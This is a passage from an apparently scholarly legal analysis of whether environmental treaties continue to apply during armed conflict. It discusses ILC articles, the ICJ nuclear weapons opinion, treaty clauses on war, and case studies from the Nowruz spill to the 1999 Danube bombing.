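The July draft also contained a precedent that the Commission later left out. In 1963 the US Defense Department's senior lawyer concluded that the new treaty banning most nuclear tests would not forbid the use of nuclear weapons in war. He argued that treaties outlawing weapons in wartime normally do so expressly, so a treaty without such wording should be presumed not to outlaw them. The same argument would count against most environmental treaties. But it is most persuasive as an argument about which acts a treaty governs, and a treaty can remain in force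 during a war without banning anything that soldiers do.

Better evidence comes from a neighbouring item on the list, multilateral law-making treaties, which set general rules for many states. Many environmental treaties could belong there too, and the Commission accepted that its categories overlap. In January 1948 the American government said that the Second World War had ended or suspended the execution of non-political treaties of this kind only "as between opposing belligerents", and that they had stayed in force between warring states and neutrals. The British government said the same month that such treaties were suspended between enemies and revived automatically with the peace.

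These letters strongly support a neutral state relying on an environmental treaty. They are much less helpful to an enemy state, because both governments thought that enemies did not have to perform such treaties towards each other during the war. Both governments also described suspension as automatic, without the notice that Article 9 requires.

However, the reason behind the British view makes it less damaging. The Foreign Office thought that enemies could not carry out these treaties because normal peaceful relations between them had stopped. This makes sense for a postal convention, which depends on both sides exchanging mail, but less sense for a duty to conserve a wetland on one's own territory, which a government can perform without dealing with the enemy. The Dutch Court of Cassation reasoned similarly in 1948 about a convention on marriage, holding that the war could have suspended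 its provisions only as far, and for as long, as they had become untenable.

The presumption in item (g) is therefore a sensible way to assign the burden of argument, but there is too little state practice to call it customary law. The case for continuation is strong between a warring state and a neutral one, and weaker between enemies. Between enemies, it is stronger for duties that each state can carry out alone than for those that require cooperation. In practice, the notice rule may matter more than the presumption, because a government that never announced a suspension will find it hard to argue later that the treaty was not in force.

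### What states told the Court in the nuclear weapons case

The General Assembly had asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some states argued that environmental law applies in war as well as in peace, and that any use of nuclear weapons would breach it. They cited ENMOD, Additional Protocol I, and the 1972 Stockholm and 1992 Rio declarations on the duty not to damage the environment of other states.

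The Government of Solomon Islands (1995) was one of the states that took this position, partly because of what nuclear powers had done in and around its territory. It held that the rules protecting the environment were "applicable to any use of nuclear weapons". By its count, only six of the 28 states that submitted written statements argued that such use could ever be lawful. These were France, Italy, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

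States on the other side argued that environmental treaties were made for peacetime. Some also questioned whether the environmental rules were binding, and some denied that ENMOD had anything to do with nuclear weapons. In a parallel case brought by the World Health Organization, the United States objected that its opponents were relying on agreements "having nothing to do with the rules of armed conflict".

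The history of the treaties gives the peacetime argument some support. Early work on the 1992 climate convention included suggestions to refer to ENMOD and to require that states use the climate only for peaceful purposes, but the final text does neither. The biodiversity convention of the same year requires a state to warn others of grave danger to their wildlife, but only "as far as possible and as appropriate".

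However, a treaty's silence about war proves little by itself, because drafters who wanted a duty to apply at all times would also have had no reason to mention war. The Court rejected a similar argument from some states that the human right to life was a peacetime rule. It had a stronger basis for doing so in that case, because the human rights treaty has a clause that bars states from suspending this right even in a national emergency. Environmental treaties rarely have a comparable clause.

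### The question of "total restraint"

The International Court of Justice (1996) did not decide between these positions. It held only that environmental treaties do not impose "total restraint", meaning a ban on an act whatever the military reason for it, and that states must take the environment into account when judging what is necessary and proportionate in pursuing legitimate military objectives.

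This passage combines two tests that lawyers usually keep apart. The law on self-defence requires a state's response as a whole to be necessary and proportionate to the attack it suffered. The law of armed conflict prohibits each individual attack from causing excessive incidental damage. The Court started from self-defence but then referred to military objectives, a term from the law of armed conflict. It held later in the opinion that any use of force must satisfy both bodies of law, so it makes sense to count environmental harm under both. A government that answered a small border raid by burning a neighbour's whole forest belt could fail the self-defence test even if enemy troops were hiding in every part of it.

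The Court drew support from three texts:

- The Rio Declaration describes warfare as "inherently destructive of sustainable development" and calls on states to respect the law protecting the environment in armed conflict. This is weak support, because the declaration does not identify that law.
- The General Assembly's 1992 resolution against wanton destruction, in the Court's reading, affirmed that environmental considerations are part of applying the law of war.
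- The Court's own order of 1995 about French nuclear tests had mentioned states' obligations "to respect and protect the natural environment". The Court now added that this also applied to the actual use of nuclear weapons in war.

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice concluded that environmental law did not specifically prohibit these weapons but did indicate important factors to consider when applying the law of armed conflict. The Court identified the most directly relevant law as the UN Charter's rules on force, the law of armed conflict and any relevant treaties on nuclear weapons, and did not include environmental treaties.

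Governments can read the Court's reasoning in two ways. On the narrower reading, environmental treaties impose no duties of their own on how a state fights, and serve only as a reminder to commanders that nature has value. On the broader reading, the treaties continue to bind, and the Court rejected only the extreme claim that they override self-defence. The broader reading seems better, because the judges would not have needed to ask how much restraint the treaties required if they had thought none of them applied. But they never said that the treaties do apply, so the Commission was right to call the support indirect.

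The reasoning also has limits that favour keeping environmental treaties in force. It depends on self-defence, so a state that started the war unlawfully could not rely on it in the same way. It also concerns duties that would stop a state from using force, so it gives a state no reason to stop reporting pollution or keeping a list of protected sites.

### When a treaty conflicts with the law of war

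Suppose a treaty clearly forbids damaging a forest, and the law of war permits a proportionate attack on enemy guns among the trees. On a strict definition, two rules conflict only if a state cannot obey both. A commander could obey both by holding fire, so the rules would not conflict and the treaty's ban would still apply. On a broader definition, a ban also conflicts with a permission, and the more specific rule, usually the law of war, would prevail.

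Under the strict definition, environmental treaties would greatly restrict military operations, probably much more than the states that joined them expected. The definition would also come close to the total restraint that the Court rejected. The International Law Commission avoided this outcome in 2011 by writing in its commentary that the continuation of treaties does not affect the role of the law of armed conflict as lex specialis.

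The International Court of Justice returned to environmental treaties in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The opinion's headings on the applicable law include the UN Charter, the climate treaties, the law of the sea, other environmental treaties and customary law, but none of these concerns armed conflict. The Court's 1996 opinion is still its main statement on environmental treaties in war.

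The 2025 opinion is still useful on the general meaning of lex specialis. The Court rejected some states' argument that the climate treaties displaced other law on the subject. It held that a special rule displaces another only if the two are actually inconsistent or if states evidently meant one to exclude the other. Applied in wartime, this standard would support the middle position the Commission took in its 2022 commentary.

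### Four scholarly approaches

Legal scholars have looked for firmer answers than the Court gave. In *A New Shield for the Environment* (2000), Silja Vöneky argued that whether a treaty stays in force depends largely on whose interests it protects. A treaty that protects the environment for the community of states as a whole should continue even between enemies, because other states still have an interest in it. This argument works well for treaties on the ozone layer or the high seas. It is less clear for a treaty about sites inside national borders, though the Ramsar Convention describes migratory birds as an international resource, which brings it closer to Vöneky's category.

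Britta Sjöstedt's 2016 doctoral thesis on multilateral environmental agreements and armed conflict paid more attention to what these treaties can do if they continue in war. She stressed that they have secretariats, regular conferences and lists of protected sites, which can be used to respond to a war as it develops. She favoured interpreting the agreements and the law of war so that they support each other. Her approach does not depend on reading a conservation treaty as a rule about what may be attacked. Its weakness is that treaty bodies usually need the cooperation of the government concerned, and a government at war may refuse them access.

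In a 2015 book, Daniëlla Dam-de Jong examined the management of natural resources, especially in civil wars. She also used environmental law to interpret older rules on property and resources, as the Commission later did for occupied territory. A state's environmental treaties are easier to keep in force during a civil war, because the other parties are usually not its enemies. But rebels are not parties to the treaties, even when they control the natural resources.

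Karen Hulme worked mainly within the law of armed conflict. In a 2010 article, she asked what the duty of care in Article 55 of Additional Protocol I requires, and argued that it could be more than an empty phrase. Her approach is useful in practice because environmental knowledge and standards, if they help define care, remain relevant even when the treaty that contains them is suspended. But it only helps against states that accept the duty, which the Protocol links to very serious damage.

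These approaches are mostly compatible because they address different questions. Vöneky offers the best reason for keeping a treaty in force between enemies, and Sjöstedt the best account of what the treaty can then achieve. Hulme's approach is the most likely to persuade a military lawyer assessing a particular attack, because it starts from rules that armies already apply.

### The shelled marsh, step by step

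In the earlier example of the marsh, the attacker and the owner are at war, and both are parties to the Ramsar Convention. The marsh's birds spend the winter in a third state, which is also a party but is neutral. The table shows how the 2011 articles would apply to the attacker's relations with the owner and with the neutral state.

| Step | Attacker and owner | Attacker and neutral party |
|---|---|---|
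| No automatic end (Article 3) | The war alone does not suspend the convention | Same |
| Clause on war (Article 4) | None | None |
| Interpretation (Article 5) | Not conclusive, but the exception for "urgent national interests" suggests that the convention can cope with emergencies | Same, and the shared interest in the birds supports continuation |
| Factors (Article 6) | Conservation and more than 170 parties favour continuation; a long, intense war may prevent cooperation | Nearly every factor favours continuation |
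| Indicative list (Article 7) | Presumption of continuation, with little practice behind it | Presumption of continuation, which the 1948 letters support |
| Notice (Article 9) | In force unless the attacker gives notice; the owner may object | In force; a suspension limited to the owner would not affect the neutral party |
| Separable parts (Article 11) | Consultation on shared wetlands could stop while other duties continue | No clear reason to suspend anything |

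The convention is therefore probably in force between the enemies and almost certainly in force between the attacker and the neutral party. The attacker could not change this by sending a notice on the morning of the attack, because the other parties would still have a reasonable time to object. A notice sent after the shelling would be too late to excuse it.

Self-defence could change the result. If the owner had started the war and was firing rockets from the marsh, the attacker could suspend any duty under the convention that prevented it from firing back. It could not cite self-defence to stop reporting on its own wetlands. If the attacker had started the war, it could not suspend the convention for its own benefit. But the two governments would almost certainly disagree about who the aggressor was, and under the articles, that decision falls mainly to the Security Council, where any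 permanent member can block it.

The convention helps the owner much less with the shelling itself, because the owner would have to rely on the vague duty to plan for the conservation of listed wetlands. The neutral party would have to rely on the same duty, even though its treaty relations with the attacker are more secure.

The neutral party could instead invoke the general duty to respect the environment of other states, which does not depend on the convention. But it would have to prove that the shelling had harmed its own environment. It could measure the damage if polluted water flowed across its border from the marsh, but if fewer birds arrived the next winter, the attacker could blame hunting, drought or disease elsewhere on their route.

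The law of armed conflict already forbids shelling the marsh unless it has become a military objective, so the convention could conflict with that law only if the marsh had become one. The owner could not then use the convention to veto a proportionate strike, but the attacker could hardly claim not to know that a listed marsh was valuable.

It is harder to say whether the neutral party's claim would also fail if the strike was lawful. The proportionality rules allow incidental harm, but the neutral party could argue that it chose not to join the war and never agreed to bear that harm. The attacker could reply that neutrality protects a state from invasion and bombardment, but not from the side effects of lawful fighting elsewhere. The 2011 articles do not settle this, because they do not affect the law of neutrality.

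## What environmental treaties say about war in their own text

The 2011 articles put a treaty's own clause on war before every other test, but few environmental treaties have such a clause. Dam-de Jong (2013), in *International law and governance of natural resources*, cites a UNEP count in which about 20 percent of these treaties had provisions discontinuing them in war. The rest did not address the question or did so unclearly. The figure is hard to interpret because many clauses about war or armed forces leave the treaty in force. Some exempt warships in peacetime as well, and others only affect who pays for an oil spill.

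### Permission to suspend

Article XIX of the United Nations' *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution of the Sea by Oil* (1954) contains the plainest permission to stop carrying out an environmental treaty in war. The convention banned tankers from discharging oil within 50 nautical miles of most coasts. A government that considered itself affected by "war or other hostilities" could suspend all or part of the convention, even if it was neutral. For instance, a neutral state whose ports had filled with ships avoiding a war zone might have suspended its duty to provide facilities for their oily waste.

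The suspending government had to give notice immediately and end the suspension as soon as the war no longer justified it. Unlike under the 2011 articles, other parties could not block the suspension by objecting. They could take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, but it would have been hard to prove that a government did not really consider itself affected.

Article XIX also implies that war did not suspend the convention automatically, so a government that sent no notice remained bound.

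MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, replaced the 1954 convention in relations between states that joined both. It has no suspension clause. Its negotiators may have wanted the rules to continue in war, or may have been content to leave the matter to general treaty law. Either way, a government can no longer suspend its duties on oil pollution just by announcing that a war affects it.

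### Exemptions for warships and military activity

MARPOL exempts navies whether or not there is a war. Under Article 3(3), as reproduced by the IEA Database Project, the convention "shall not apply to any warship, naval auxiliary or other ship" that a state owns or operates and is using only for non-commercial government service.

Suppose a navy supply ship and a commercial tanker sail under the same flag. In peace and in war, MARPOL exempts the supply ship but applies to the tanker. The 1954 convention also exempted the supply ship, because Article II excluded naval auxiliaries, but in a war the government could have released the tanker from the rules too.

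Each party must still take measures to make its exempt ships act consistently with MARPOL "so far as is reasonable and practicable", provided that the measures do not impair military operations. A navy would struggle to justify dumping waste oil on a routine voyage, but could easily justify it for a ship under fire.

Article 236 of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention has very similar wording. The convention's rules on the marine environment "do not apply to any warship" or to state aircraft, but the article does not exempt armed forces as a whole. If soldiers on shore blew up an oil terminal and polluted the sea, their government could not rely on Article 236, because they used neither a vessel nor an aircraft. It is less clear whether a warship that shelled the terminal would be exempt. The words cover any warship, but they make most sense as a rule about how navies run their ships, not about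 what they fire at.

Article 298 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets states exclude disputes over military activities from compulsory settlement by courts and tribunals. China had done so before an arbitral tribunal considered its island building in the South China Sea. But because China had consistently described the work as civilian, the tribunal found that the exclusion did not apply, and it ruled in 2016 that the work had breached China's environmental duties. China could probably have avoided the ruling by openly calling the work military.

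### Duties that continue in war

The United Nations' *Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997), in force since 2014, covers rivers and lakes that states share. Under Article 29, these waters and their installations "shall enjoy the protection accorded by" the law that applies in international and non-international armed conflict.

Dam-de Jong sets out two readings of this clause, in which the law of war either adds to the convention's duties or replaces them. The International Law Commission, which drafted the text, preferred the first reading in its 1994 commentary and wrote that the articles "remain in effect even in time of armed conflict". An online guide to the convention, UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 29*, gives the same reading. Article 30 supports this reading, because it requires states to keep exchanging data and consulting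 through indirect channels when serious obstacles prevent direct contact. War is an obvious example.

A state at war would therefore still have to take appropriate measures to avoid significant harm to its neighbours when it uses a shared river. If it opened its own dam to flood an enemy crossing and ruined farmland in a neutral state downstream, the neutral state could invoke this duty. Article 29 adds little, since it only refers to rules that already bind the parties.

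The African Union's *Revised African Convention on the Conservation of Nature and Natural Resources* (2003) goes much further. Article XV requires parties to "take every practical measure" to protect the environment during armed conflict. They may not use, or threaten to use, weapons or methods of combat that they intend or can expect to cause "widespread, long-term, or severe harm". Any one of these three criteria is enough, whereas Additional Protocol I requires all three. Parties must also prevent the development, production, testing and transfer of such weapons, which ENMOD does not require, and restore areas that war has damaged.

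Article XV appears to cover civil wars, since it is not limited to wars between states. As written, it is probably one of the strictest environmental rules on warfare in any treaty. But the convention needed only 15 ratifications to enter into force and still did not do so until July 2016. It sends unresolved disputes to the Court of Justice of the African Union, which has never begun work. A government under attack could also try to stretch the exception for "defence of human life".

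Article 22 of the 1992 Biodiversity Convention is more ambiguous. It preserves parties' rights under existing treaties unless exercising those rights would cause "serious damage or threat to biological diversity". Dam-de Jong infers that a state may not use its rights under the law of war, such as the right to attack military objectives, in a way that seriously damages biodiversity. The wording allows this reading, but it would come close to the "total restraint" that the International Court of Justice in 1996 refused to find in environmental treaties. A military lawyer is unlikely to accept that a clause that does not mention war imposes such a strict limit.

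### War as a trigger for action

Article 11(4) of the 1972 World Heritage Convention allows the committee that runs the convention to place a site on the List of World Heritage in Danger because of "the outbreak or the threat of an armed conflict". This implies that the convention still applies during war. Listing draws attention to a site and can bring it money and expert help. In urgent cases the committee can list a site at any time. Dam-de Jong notes that the committee has used the procedure for parks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Côte d'Ivoire.

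Article 6(3) of the World Heritage Convention might forbid an attack, although danger listing does not. Parties agree not to take "any deliberate measures which might damage directly or indirectly" heritage in another party's territory. If the marsh in the earlier example were also a World Heritage site, its owner would have a much better claim under Article 6(3) than under the Ramsar Convention. Dam-de Jong reads the rule as covering harmful logging and mining by foreign forces as well as attacks.

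The article requires the measure to be deliberate, not the damage. This weakens the reply an attacker would probably make, that the damage was incidental to a strike on something else. A planned strike on a fuel depot beside the marsh is a deliberate measure that might damage the marsh indirectly. If the law of war permitted the strike, the attacker could still argue that the law of war prevails as the more specific law (lex specialis).

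### Acts of war and liability

Some treaties make a private operator pay for pollution even without proof of fault. Under Article III of the *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage* (1969), a tanker's owner is not liable if it proves that the damage resulted from "an act of war, hostilities, civil war, insurrection" or an exceptional natural event. The 1992 version keeps this exclusion. A separate international fund compensates victims in some cases where the owner is not liable, such as a terrorist attack on a tanker, but it does not cover acts of war either.

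The 1963 Vienna convention on nuclear liability frees a nuclear plant's operator from liability if an accident is "directly due to an act of armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection". The 1960 Paris convention, which mainly covers western Europe, has a similar exclusion.

These clauses do not suspend the treaties. If a tanker runs aground during a war because its captain is drunk, the owner still has to pay. The harder cases are those in which war is only part of the cause:

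- A tanker hits rocks after a warring state jams its satellite navigation. The owner would have to prove that the jamming caused the spill, and the victims could blame poor seamanship.
- Shelling cuts a nuclear plant's power lines, and the reactor overheats days later because the operator had neglected the backup generators. The victims could argue that the accident was not "directly" due to the war.

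The exclusions are understandable, since a shipowner or power company can do little to prevent an attack and would find it hard to insure against one. But they deprive victims of their quickest route to compensation. The attacking state may still owe reparation, but that is a separate claim, which fishermen with an oiled coast usually need their own government to bring.

### National-interest exceptions

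Article 2(5) of the Ramsar Convention lets a state remove one of its wetlands from the convention's list, or reduce the listed boundaries, because of "urgent national interests". The article does not mention war or suspend the convention. A government that used it would still have to report the change and promote the wise use of its wetlands, including unlisted ones. The main weakness is that the government itself decides what is urgent.

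The Organisation of African Unity's 1968 *African Convention on the Conservation of Nature and Natural Resources* has a much broader exception. It does not affect states' responsibilities concerning "the paramount interest of the State", and a government at war could claim that almost anything served this interest. The 2003 revision removed this exception and requires parties to report promptly when they act under the remaining exceptions.

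The old exception still matters between some states. If a party to the 2003 convention fights a state that has joined only the 1968 one, the 1968 text governs relations between them, and neither can hold the other to Article XV.

### What silence permits

Like most environmental treaties, CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, has no clause about war. This silence can be read to mean that the treaty continues in wartime. Negotiators had written a right to suspend into the 1954 convention on oil pollution at sea, so a state cannot easily claim that right under a treaty that leaves it out. The silence can also be read to mean that the treaty does not regulate attacks. The US Defense Department's senior lawyer drew a similar inference about the nuclear test ban in 1963.

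The two inferences are compatible, and together they suggest that a treaty which does not mention war stays in force during one, but restricts attacks only if one of its ordinary duties clearly covers them. Under CITES, a state at war must therefore keep controlling the ivory trade, even if its own soldiers want to sell tusks. But CITES does not forbid shelling an elephant reserve, because shelling is not trade.

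Dam-de Jong reads the International Law Commission's 2011 list as a strong presumption that environmental treaties continue during war. But in a draft, the Commission described its presumptions as weak, which fits the limited evidence better.

If a treaty does not address war, states can also use the ordinary grounds for suspension in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. If shelling completely destroyed a protected wetland, the state responsible for it could argue that its duties there had become impossible to perform. According to Dam-de Jong, losing control of the wetland to an invader would not be enough.

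Another ground is a material breach, meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. It mostly helps a state that the breach specially affects. Other parties can suspend the treaty on their own only if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as it might under a disarmament treaty, where each state gives up weapons because the others do. A country that protects its birds, by contrast, does not usually become less safe when another country stops protecting its own. Dam-de Jong thinks few environmental treaties resemble disarmament treaties in this way, although the emission targets in the Kyoto Protocol might.

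A government at war may not need to suspend its environmental treaty duties, because many of them are flexible. The Biodiversity Convention requires general conservation measures only in accordance with each party's "particular conditions and capabilities". A government that has moved its park rangers to the front could use this wording to justify doing less.

### Military emissions under the climate treaties

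The 1992 climate convention and the 2015 Paris Agreement have no clause on whether they apply in war. Pantazopoulos (2024) presumes in *Navigating legal frontiers* that they do, based on the 2011 articles. Neither treaty exempts armed forces, but the rules on counting and reporting emissions favour them in both peace and war.

People often say that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol exempted the military, but the exemption was only partial. Fuel that armed forces burned at home counted towards a country's total. A decision that governments adopted alongside the protocol left two kinds of emissions out of national totals:

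- emissions from fuel sold to ships and aircraft for international transport
- emissions from "multilateral operations pursuant to the Charter of the United Nations"

Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments had to report emissions from multilateral operations and international transport separately from their national totals. A state fighting alone could not use the exclusion for multilateral operations, though it might count some of its navy's fuel as international transport. The United States had pushed for special treatment of military operations but never ratified the protocol.

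Under the Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own target and decides what that target covers. The reporting rules are stricter, and all parties must now report every two years, although the least developed countries and small island states have more discretion. The first reports were due at the end of 2024, and the second are due at the end of 2026. Each includes a national inventory of emissions, which should cover domestic military fuel.

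Military emissions are not exempt from reporting, but a government does not have to publish a separate figure for its armed forces. The inventory guidelines put military fuel in a residual category for energy use that does not fit elsewhere, and a government can combine the military data with other data or mark it as confidential.

Pantazopoulos writes that military emissions are usually "shrouded in secrecy". CEOBS and Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British group, estimated in 2022 that armed forces cause about 5.5 percent of global emissions. They extrapolated from the few militaries that publish usable data. The United States, whose armed forces are among the largest emitters, left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 and no longer has to report under it.

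A country also does not have to report emissions that its attacks cause in another country. National inventories cover emissions within a country's own territory, so those from a bombed fuel depot belong in the inventory of the country that was attacked, if anyone there can measure them.

Some of the Paris Agreement's other provisions could still matter in war. Pantazopoulos points to Article 5, under which parties should conserve forests and other stores of carbon "as appropriate". The article could guide an occupying power that manages captured forests, but it is too flexible to stop a commander from attacking troops in a forest.

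### The clauses compared

| Clause type | Example | Effect in war | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to suspend | 1954 oil pollution convention, Article XIX | A government that considers itself affected may suspend all or part of the treaty by giving notice | The government judges for itself whether the war affects it |
| Military exemption | Law of the Sea Convention, Article 236; MARPOL, Article 3(3) | No change, because warships are already exempt in peacetime | Navies have only a loose duty to act consistently with the rules |
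| Reference to the law of war | 1997 Watercourses Convention, Article 29 | The treaty probably continues alongside the law of war | The clause adds no new limit on attacks |
| Express wartime duties | 2003 African nature convention, Article XV | Parties must protect nature, avoid serious harm and restore damaged areas | Enforcement is weak, and the article does not bind states that joined only the 1968 convention |
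| Trigger for action | World Heritage Convention, Article 11(4) | The committee can list a threatened site and direct help to it | Listing does not forbid attacks |
| Exclusion of liability | 1969 oil spill convention, Article III; 1963 nuclear liability convention, Article IV | The shipowner or plant operator does not pay for damage that an act of war caused | Victims must seek reparation from a state |
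| National-interest exception | Ramsar Convention, Article 2(5) | A state may delist or shrink its own wetland | The state decides what is urgent |
| Silence | CITES; Paris Agreement | The treaty presumably continues | Its duties rarely cover attacks |

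## Environmental treaties in wars from 1980 to 2021

Since most environmental treaties do not mention war, the best remaining evidence of whether they continue is what states did when war came. Five cases provide some of this evidence, and the same four questions apply to each:

- Did any party claim that the treaty was suspended?
- Did the treaty's committees and secretariat keep working?
- Did anyone invoke the treaty against a state at war?
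- Did that state then behave differently?

### The Nowruz oil spill of 1983

The *Kuwait Regional Convention for Co-operation on the Protection of the Marine Environment* (1978), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, commits the eight states around the Persian Gulf to prevent marine pollution and cooperate in emergencies. It also set up the Regional Organization for the Protection of the Marine Environment (ROPME). According to UNEP's *ROPME sea area*, the negotiators coined the name "ROPME sea area" because they needed a term for the water that every state would accept.

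The *Kuwait Regional Convention for Co-operation on the Protection of the Marine Environment* (1978) entered into force for Iraq in June 1979 and for Iran in June 1980, according to the legal database ECOLEX. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, so the convention bound both states throughout their eight-year war.

In early 1983 a well in Iran's offshore Nowruz field began to leak about 1,500 barrels of oil a day. *Nowruz*, by Cedre, a French centre that studies water pollution, attributes the leak to a supply ship that hit the rig on 24 January. *Nowruz Oil Field; Persian Gulf, Iran*, by the US ocean agency NOAA, attributes it to a tanker that hit the rig on 10 February. Iran blamed Iraqi bombers. That spring Iraqi aircraft hit a nearby platform, which at first leaked about 5,000 barrels a day. Cedre puts the total spilled at 260,000 tonnes, or nearly two million barrels.

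Iran invoked the convention first, accusing Iraq in April of violating the convention's "text and spirit", its protocol on oil emergencies, and "Article 35 of the Geneva Convention". Iran presumably meant Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, which neither state had joined.

Iraq replied in *Letter dated 5 May 1983 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1983), which the United Nations circulated. Iraq denied any part in the collision and complained that Iran had waited a long time before commenting on the pollution, although the convention obliged Iran to inform ROPME's council immediately. Iraq attributed the other leaks to military operations in an area it had declared a war zone.

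In October Iran's ambassador forwarded a communiqué claiming that ROPME's regulations "strictly prohibit military attacks on oil installations" (Rajaie Khorassani, 1983, *Letter dated 14 October 1983 from the Permanent Representative*). This overstated the law, because the convention imposes general duties to prevent pollution but does not ban such attacks. Iraq then broadened its position considerably in a second letter, saying that the convention and its protocol "have no effect in cases of armed conflict" (United Nations, 1983, *Letter dated 23 December 1983 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*).

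The two Iraqi letters are hard to reconcile. Iraq may have meant that the convention governed accidents during the war but not military operations, which would fit the distinction it drew in May between the collision and the bombed wells. But the December letter contains no such limit. A state that accuses its enemy of breaching a treaty in the third year of a war also cannot easily argue that the treaty has no effect in wartime. Under the International Law Commission's later 2011 articles, a state could lose its right to suspend a treaty by behaving this way.

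Iraq claimed in its December letter that the convention did not cover armed conflict at all, so the letter was not a notice of suspension. But it is the kind of evidence the Commission's 2011 commentary lacked, because a government at war openly stated that an environmental treaty did not apply.

ROPME kept working in the meantime and held an extraordinary session on the spill, which both Iran and Iraq attended. The main obstacle was safety, because Iraq had announced on 2 March that it would treat any ship near the damaged platforms as a military target. Iraq offered a limited ceasefire so that crews could cap the wells. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran turns down cease-fire to allow Gulf oil cleanup* (1983), Iran rejected the offer and demanded that Iraq first guarantee the crews' safety and withdraw its threat to shipping.

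Time's *As ministers fiddle, a menacing oil slick continues to spread* reports that the talks then stalled. The UN was willing to oversee a ceasefire, but Iraq wanted terms that would stop Iran from using the pause to rearm. Iran wanted Iraq to admit responsibility for bombing the wells, which Iraq called an accident. Meanwhile, the slick threatened the desalination plants that supplied most of Qatar's drinking water.

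In the May letter, Iraq attributed its offer to an appeal from its "Arab brothers in the Gulf" rather than to the convention. It added that if their interests had not been at stake, its natural position would have been to prevent the repairs and so cause Iran the greatest possible damage.

Iranian technicians capped the first well on 18 September without any agreement, and eleven people died in the operation. The second well burned for about two years until crews capped it in March 1985.

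The UN Security Council also intervened with a resolution on 31 October, *The situation between Iran and Iraq* (1983), which called on both states to stop fighting around offshore installations and to avoid endangering marine life in the Gulf. The resolution did not mention the Kuwait Convention, even though it was the obvious treaty to cite.

### The Gulf War of 1990–1991

Seven years later the same convention applied to another war. Iraq and Kuwait were both parties, as were Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf monarchies in the coalition against Iraq, but the United States, the United Kingdom and France were not. Iran, now neutral, was also a party, and its coastline was at risk.

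ROPME's secretariat was in Kuwait, which Iraq occupied from August 1990 until the end of February 1991. The occupation badly affected the organisation, as an annex to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Working Group on Oceanographic Co-operation in the ROPME Sea Area* (1991) shows. UN agencies meeting in Geneva in early February, soon after Iraq had begun releasing oil into the Gulf, agreed that ROPME needed "revitalization" and gave UNEP the leading role in it.

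ROPME recovered quickly with this help. Its technical experts met in Bahrain on 26 and 27 February, during the last days of the ground war, and endorsed UNEP's outline of a plan for the region. On 24 April a UN team that included three experts from the region moved into ROPME's offices in Kuwait to coordinate surveys of the sea, air and land. By June, Japan, Norway and the Netherlands had given or promised about $2.6 million towards a plan that would cost $3 million to $3.5 million.

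National agencies did most of the spill response at sea. At the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's meeting that June, a Saudi official said that crews had recovered 1.4 million barrels of oil and protected the desalination plants. He estimated the spill at 6 to 8 million barrels.

The convention seems to have played little part in the legal case against Iraq. Governments argued mainly about the law of war, and when the Security Council held Iraq liable for environmental damage in April 1991, it relied on the illegality of the invasion. That illegality was a better basis for claims than the convention because it covered every kind of loss, without proof that a pollution treaty applied to acts of war.

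Iraq does not seem to have repeated its 1983 argument. It claimed instead that American aircraft had caused the spill by bombing Iraqi tankers. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state that defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within a rule tends to confirm the rule. One could argue similarly that Iraq accepted a duty not to pollute the Gulf, since it disputed only who had done so. But that duty could equally have come from the law of war, and a government accused of a disaster may find denial easier than a legal argument.

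The convention did not visibly restrain Iraq. Its forces went on to blow up Kuwait's oil wells in the month after the spill began.

### World Heritage parks in the Congo

The Democratic Republic of the Congo has five natural World Heritage sites, which together cover more than 60,000 square kilometres. They suffered from the arrival of Rwandan refugees in 1994 and then from wars in 1996–1997 and 1998–2003. The World Heritage Committee put Virunga on its danger list in 1994, Garamba in 1996, Kahuzi-Biega and the Okapi reserve in 1997, and Salonga in 1999.

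The Congolese government did not claim that the convention was suspended, and had good reason not to, because the convention brought in money and attention. From 2000, UNESCO, the UN agency that hosts the convention's secretariat, ran a programme with the Congolese parks agency and several conservation groups that paid rangers on both sides of the front line. Rebels are not parties to treaties, but rangers employed by the government's parks agency continued to carry out the convention's purpose in territory that the government had lost.

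The committee and UNESCO also appealed to neighbouring governments, including those of Rwanda and Uganda, whose troops controlled much of the east. Uganda had been a party to the World Heritage Convention since 1987, so it had a duty not to take deliberate measures that might damage Congolese sites. Rwanda did not join until December 2000, more than two years into the second war, so UNESCO could not hold it to the convention before then.

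These appeals were not formal legal claims. When the Congo sued Uganda at the International Court of Justice, the Court based its 2005 findings on looted resources mainly on the bans on pillage and an occupier's duties. The Security Council also treated the problem as theft. In *Second report on the protection of the environment*, written for the International Law Commission, Jacobsson (2015) shows that the Council's resolutions on the Congo first expressed concern about the exploitation of natural resources and, from February 2001, focused on plunder.

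The convention had little effect on the fighting forces. Garamba had about 30 northern white rhinos in the mid-1990s, the last known wild population, and poachers killed nearly all of them within about a decade. The one modest success was in Virunga, where settlers, many of them from Rwanda, cleared about 15 square kilometres of gorilla forest within weeks in mid-2004 but stopped after UNESCO, conservation groups and foreign governments protested. Rwanda was a party by then, but the convention's influence cannot be separated from that of the donors.

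The parks' survival as institutions was the main achievement. They still had boundaries, staff and foreign support when the second war ended, which made recovery possible. The committee took Salonga off the danger list in 2021, after 22 years.

### The Danube in 1999

NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia released chemicals from several industrial sites on or near the Danube. At Pančevo, UNEP's investigators found that more than 2,000 tonnes of ethylene dichloride, a toxic solvent, had escaped, some of it into a canal that leads to the river.

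The 1994 Danube River Protection Convention had entered into force only five months before the bombing. It requires its parties to prevent pollution that crosses borders and to warn each other of accidents. Yugoslavia did not become a party until 2003, so it could not have invoked the convention against anyone, and the parties had no need to suspend the convention towards Yugoslavia.

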